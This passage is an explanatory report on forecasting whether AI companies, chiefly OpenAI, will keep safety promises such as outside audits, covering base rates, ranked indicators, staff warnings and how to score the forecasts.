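- If a promise counts as kept only when outsiders could confirm it, the 63% already allows for nondisclosure too, and the comparable figure is the 48%.

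In practice the last case is the most common, because outsiders usually learn that a company kept a promise from something it published.

The base rate can also overlap with a company's own record. OpenAI earned 25 of the 256 points that Wang and colleagues awarded. A forecaster who counts OpenAI's 2023 performance in its record should leave it out of the base rate, which then falls from 53.3% to 51.3%. The difference is small with 16 companies but would be considerable with six.

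Splitting promises into parts is a less obvious way to exaggerate the evidence. If each of the nine promises had three parts, and the company kept either all three or none, its record would become 21 kept out of 27, and the forecast would rise from 63% to 70% without any new information.

Forecasters can also count the same event more than once. The Hugging Face break-in led to OpenAI's pause, a class-action lawsuit and reports about earlier staff warnings. Lowering OpenAI's chances separately for its poor security, the lawsuit and the warnings would mostly count the break-in three times.

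### Trying it on OpenAI

OpenAI's record is much harder to judge than the imaginary company's, in which each promise was clearly kept or clearly broken. Here are six of OpenAI's promises, all described earlier, with the least and most favorable reading of each.

| Promise | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Kept | Kept |
| Give 20% of its 2023 computing power to superalignment | Broken | Not due until July 2027 |
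| Protect against misalignment in models rated High for cybersecurity | Broken | Kept |
| Halt development at the Critical level | Broken for an earlier model | Kept for Astra |
| Assign each new model a risk tier in four areas | Broken | Kept under another name |
| Add an independent director to the foundation | Kept | Kept |

The strict count is two out of six, which gives (5 + 2)/(10 + 6), or 44%. The generous count is five out of five, which gives 10/15, or 67%. Nearly all the difference comes from disputes over what OpenAI's documents required.

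These six are a biased sample of OpenAI's promises. Most are well known because people argued about them, and promises that OpenAI kept without controversy are missing. On the other hand, both undisputed successes required little of the company. None of the six involved letting an outsider judge OpenAI's controls, so even a complete list would be an imperfect guide to the audit.

A forecast of about 50% seems reasonable for OpenAI on the audit question, with a wide range around it. This is roughly midway between the two counts, and the evidence does not justify moving far from there.

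### Ranking the indicators

A forecaster can adjust such a figure using other facts about the company and the promise. The table ranks nine kinds of evidence by how well the research supports them as predictors of whether a company follows through. The order is a matter of judgment, especially in the lower half.

| | Indicator | Main support | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own record | Past buybacks, orders and legal compliance predicted later ones | Mostly analogy, since AI companies' records are short |
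| 2 | Cost of compliance | All 16 companies reported capabilities, but only 5 got the point for safety evaluations | AI, with strict scoring as a partial explanation |
| 3 | Closeness to current practice | Some companies had published frameworks before promising to; investment plans were more accurate near or during the year | AI and analogy |
| 4 | Outside verification | US companies completed more buybacks after they had to report them; factories kept more promises when regulators watched closely | Analogy only |
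| 5 | Legal backing | OpenAI appointed the director its deal with California required; its compliance with SB 53 is in dispute | Mostly analogy, plus a few AI cases |
| 6 | Escape clauses | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made some safeguards depend on competitors | AI cases, with no success rates |
| 7 | Budget and a named owner | Firms' spending plans predicted investment well; specific plans helped people act | Mostly analogy, with one discouraging AI case |
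| 8 | Specific wording and a date | OpenAI met a dated promise; xAI appeared to break a numerical one within a week | AI cases in both directions, plus analogy |
| 9 | Staff departures and internal warnings | Problems at OpenAI in 2024 and 2026 | AI, with no comparison group |

A company's own record comes first because past behavior predicted later behavior in so many settings, from gym visits to paper orders. The record is much less useful when the new promise is unlike the old ones, so the next two indicators may matter more for a first outside audit.

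The fee for an audit would be trivial for any of the six companies. The larger burdens are giving outsiders access to secret systems, fixing whatever they find, and having an embarrassing conclusion on record. A company can reduce these burdens by choosing a friendly auditor and defining the task narrowly, as the accord seems to allow. An audit is also easier to arrange when a standard already exists. Deutscher reports that the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives of large US companies. So a narrow audit by a friendly auditor is considerably more likely by September 2027 than a thorough one.

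Outside verification ranks fourth because it worked well when the rule covered the exact act that companies had promised. Disclosure in general may be less effective, since companies in countries with mandatory environmental reporting dropped more of their climate targets. The audit clause is a form of verification, but nobody has announced who would verify that the audit took place.

The accord has little legal backing of its own. When asked about misuse of AI, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would respond. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices. Companies could still bind themselves. If one wrote the outside audit into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for skipping the audit. If it described the audits to investors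 in a prospectus, a false description could lead to lawsuits. Either step would be easy to check and would be a good reason to raise the forecast well before any audit appears.

Lawsuits may have the same effect. According to Duball, Anthropic warned potential investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and the class action over Hugging Face alleges that OpenAI violated a California computer-crime law. A company that expects to defend its security in court has a reason to want an independent report showing that its controls work, but also a reason not to commission one that might show they don't.

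An escape clause lets a company do less, so we need little statistical evidence to conclude that it lowers the chance that the company does everything it promised. We don't know by how much. The published descriptions of the four points include no explicit exception for competitors, but a company can decide what an audit covers, so it can do less without one.

A budget and a named owner rank lower as predictors of follow-through than many managers would expect. OpenAI's superalignment team had two prominent leaders and was promised a specific share of computing power, yet reportedly never got close to that share. How the company handled the team's requests was apparently more informative than who led the team. Forecasters should give a signed contract with an auditor much more weight than the appointment of a "head of assurance".

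Specific wording is near the bottom for a similar reason. It makes a forecast much easier to score, but AI companies' record does not show that they keep precise promises more often. Vague promises can even be kept more often, since almost anything satisfies them.

### What departures and warnings reveal

People inside a company often know long before outsiders do that a promise is at risk of being broken. Outsiders hear only some of what insiders know, and usually late.

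The superalignment team's two leaders left OpenAI in May 2024, and their departure is the clearest evidence of this kind because it bore directly on the company's promise of computing power for their work. A resignation by someone who worked on something else would be weaker evidence, even if it attracted more attention, because people also leave over pay, disagreements about strategy or a better offer.

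The evidence on warnings is more recent. On the day the companies signed the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. The report drew on company emails. According to Duball's summary, executives had called for faster testing of models, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. The emails predate the break-in, so the staff's concerns were not hindsight. The *Washington Post* similarly reported in 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week. Two reports of rushed testing, two years apart, are a reason to lower the chance that OpenAI's internal controls work as the first point of the accord requires. They are much weaker evidence about whether it will hire an outside auditor.

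How far a warning should move a forecast depends on how much more often warnings precede broken promises than kept ones. Suppose that warnings become public before 60% of broken promises and 20% of kept ones. A warning is then three times as likely if the company is going to break its promise, so it lowers a 60% forecast of compliance (odds of 3 to 2) to 33% (odds of 1 to 2). If warnings instead become public before 40% of kept promises, the forecast falls only to 50%.

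Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Reporters look for ignored warnings after something has gone wrong, and seldom ask for old emails from companies where nothing happened. To find out how informative warnings are, researchers would have to collect them before knowing the outcome, at companies that go on to keep their promises as well as at those that don't.

Mass petitions are less useful still. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed an appeal. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI's researchers had helped shape it and had talked with the White House about building the tools the appeal asked for. Altman was happy to associate himself with the appeal, so it does not show that OpenAI is ignoring its staff. Employees of several rival labs signed it, so it also does little to show which companies will keep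 their promises.

### Finding out whether the forecasts were any good

Both questions would suit a public forecasting platform, where people record dated probabilities and a moderator later decides the answer. Dated forecasts matter because, once people know what happened, they tend to remember having expected it.

With six companies and two questions, there will be at most twelve answers in September 2027. One forecaster might give 48% every time, and another, who trusts the companies more, might give 80%. If the true chance is 48% in every case, the first should get an average Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.35. Despite this large difference, the second forecaster will get the better score if eight or more of the twelve answers are "yes", which has about a 16% chance of happening even if the answers are independent.

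The answers won't be independent, because the companies watch each other and will be setting audit standards together. With the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the twelve answers would give about as much information as four independent ones, so one round of questions is not enough to show whose method is better.

More questions would help, particularly ones with earlier deadlines. For example, a forecaster could check whether, by the end of March 2027, each company has named an auditor, published a charter for its board committee, or added either promise to a framework that the law requires it to follow. The answers would also let everyone update their forecasts for September while the companies still have time to act.
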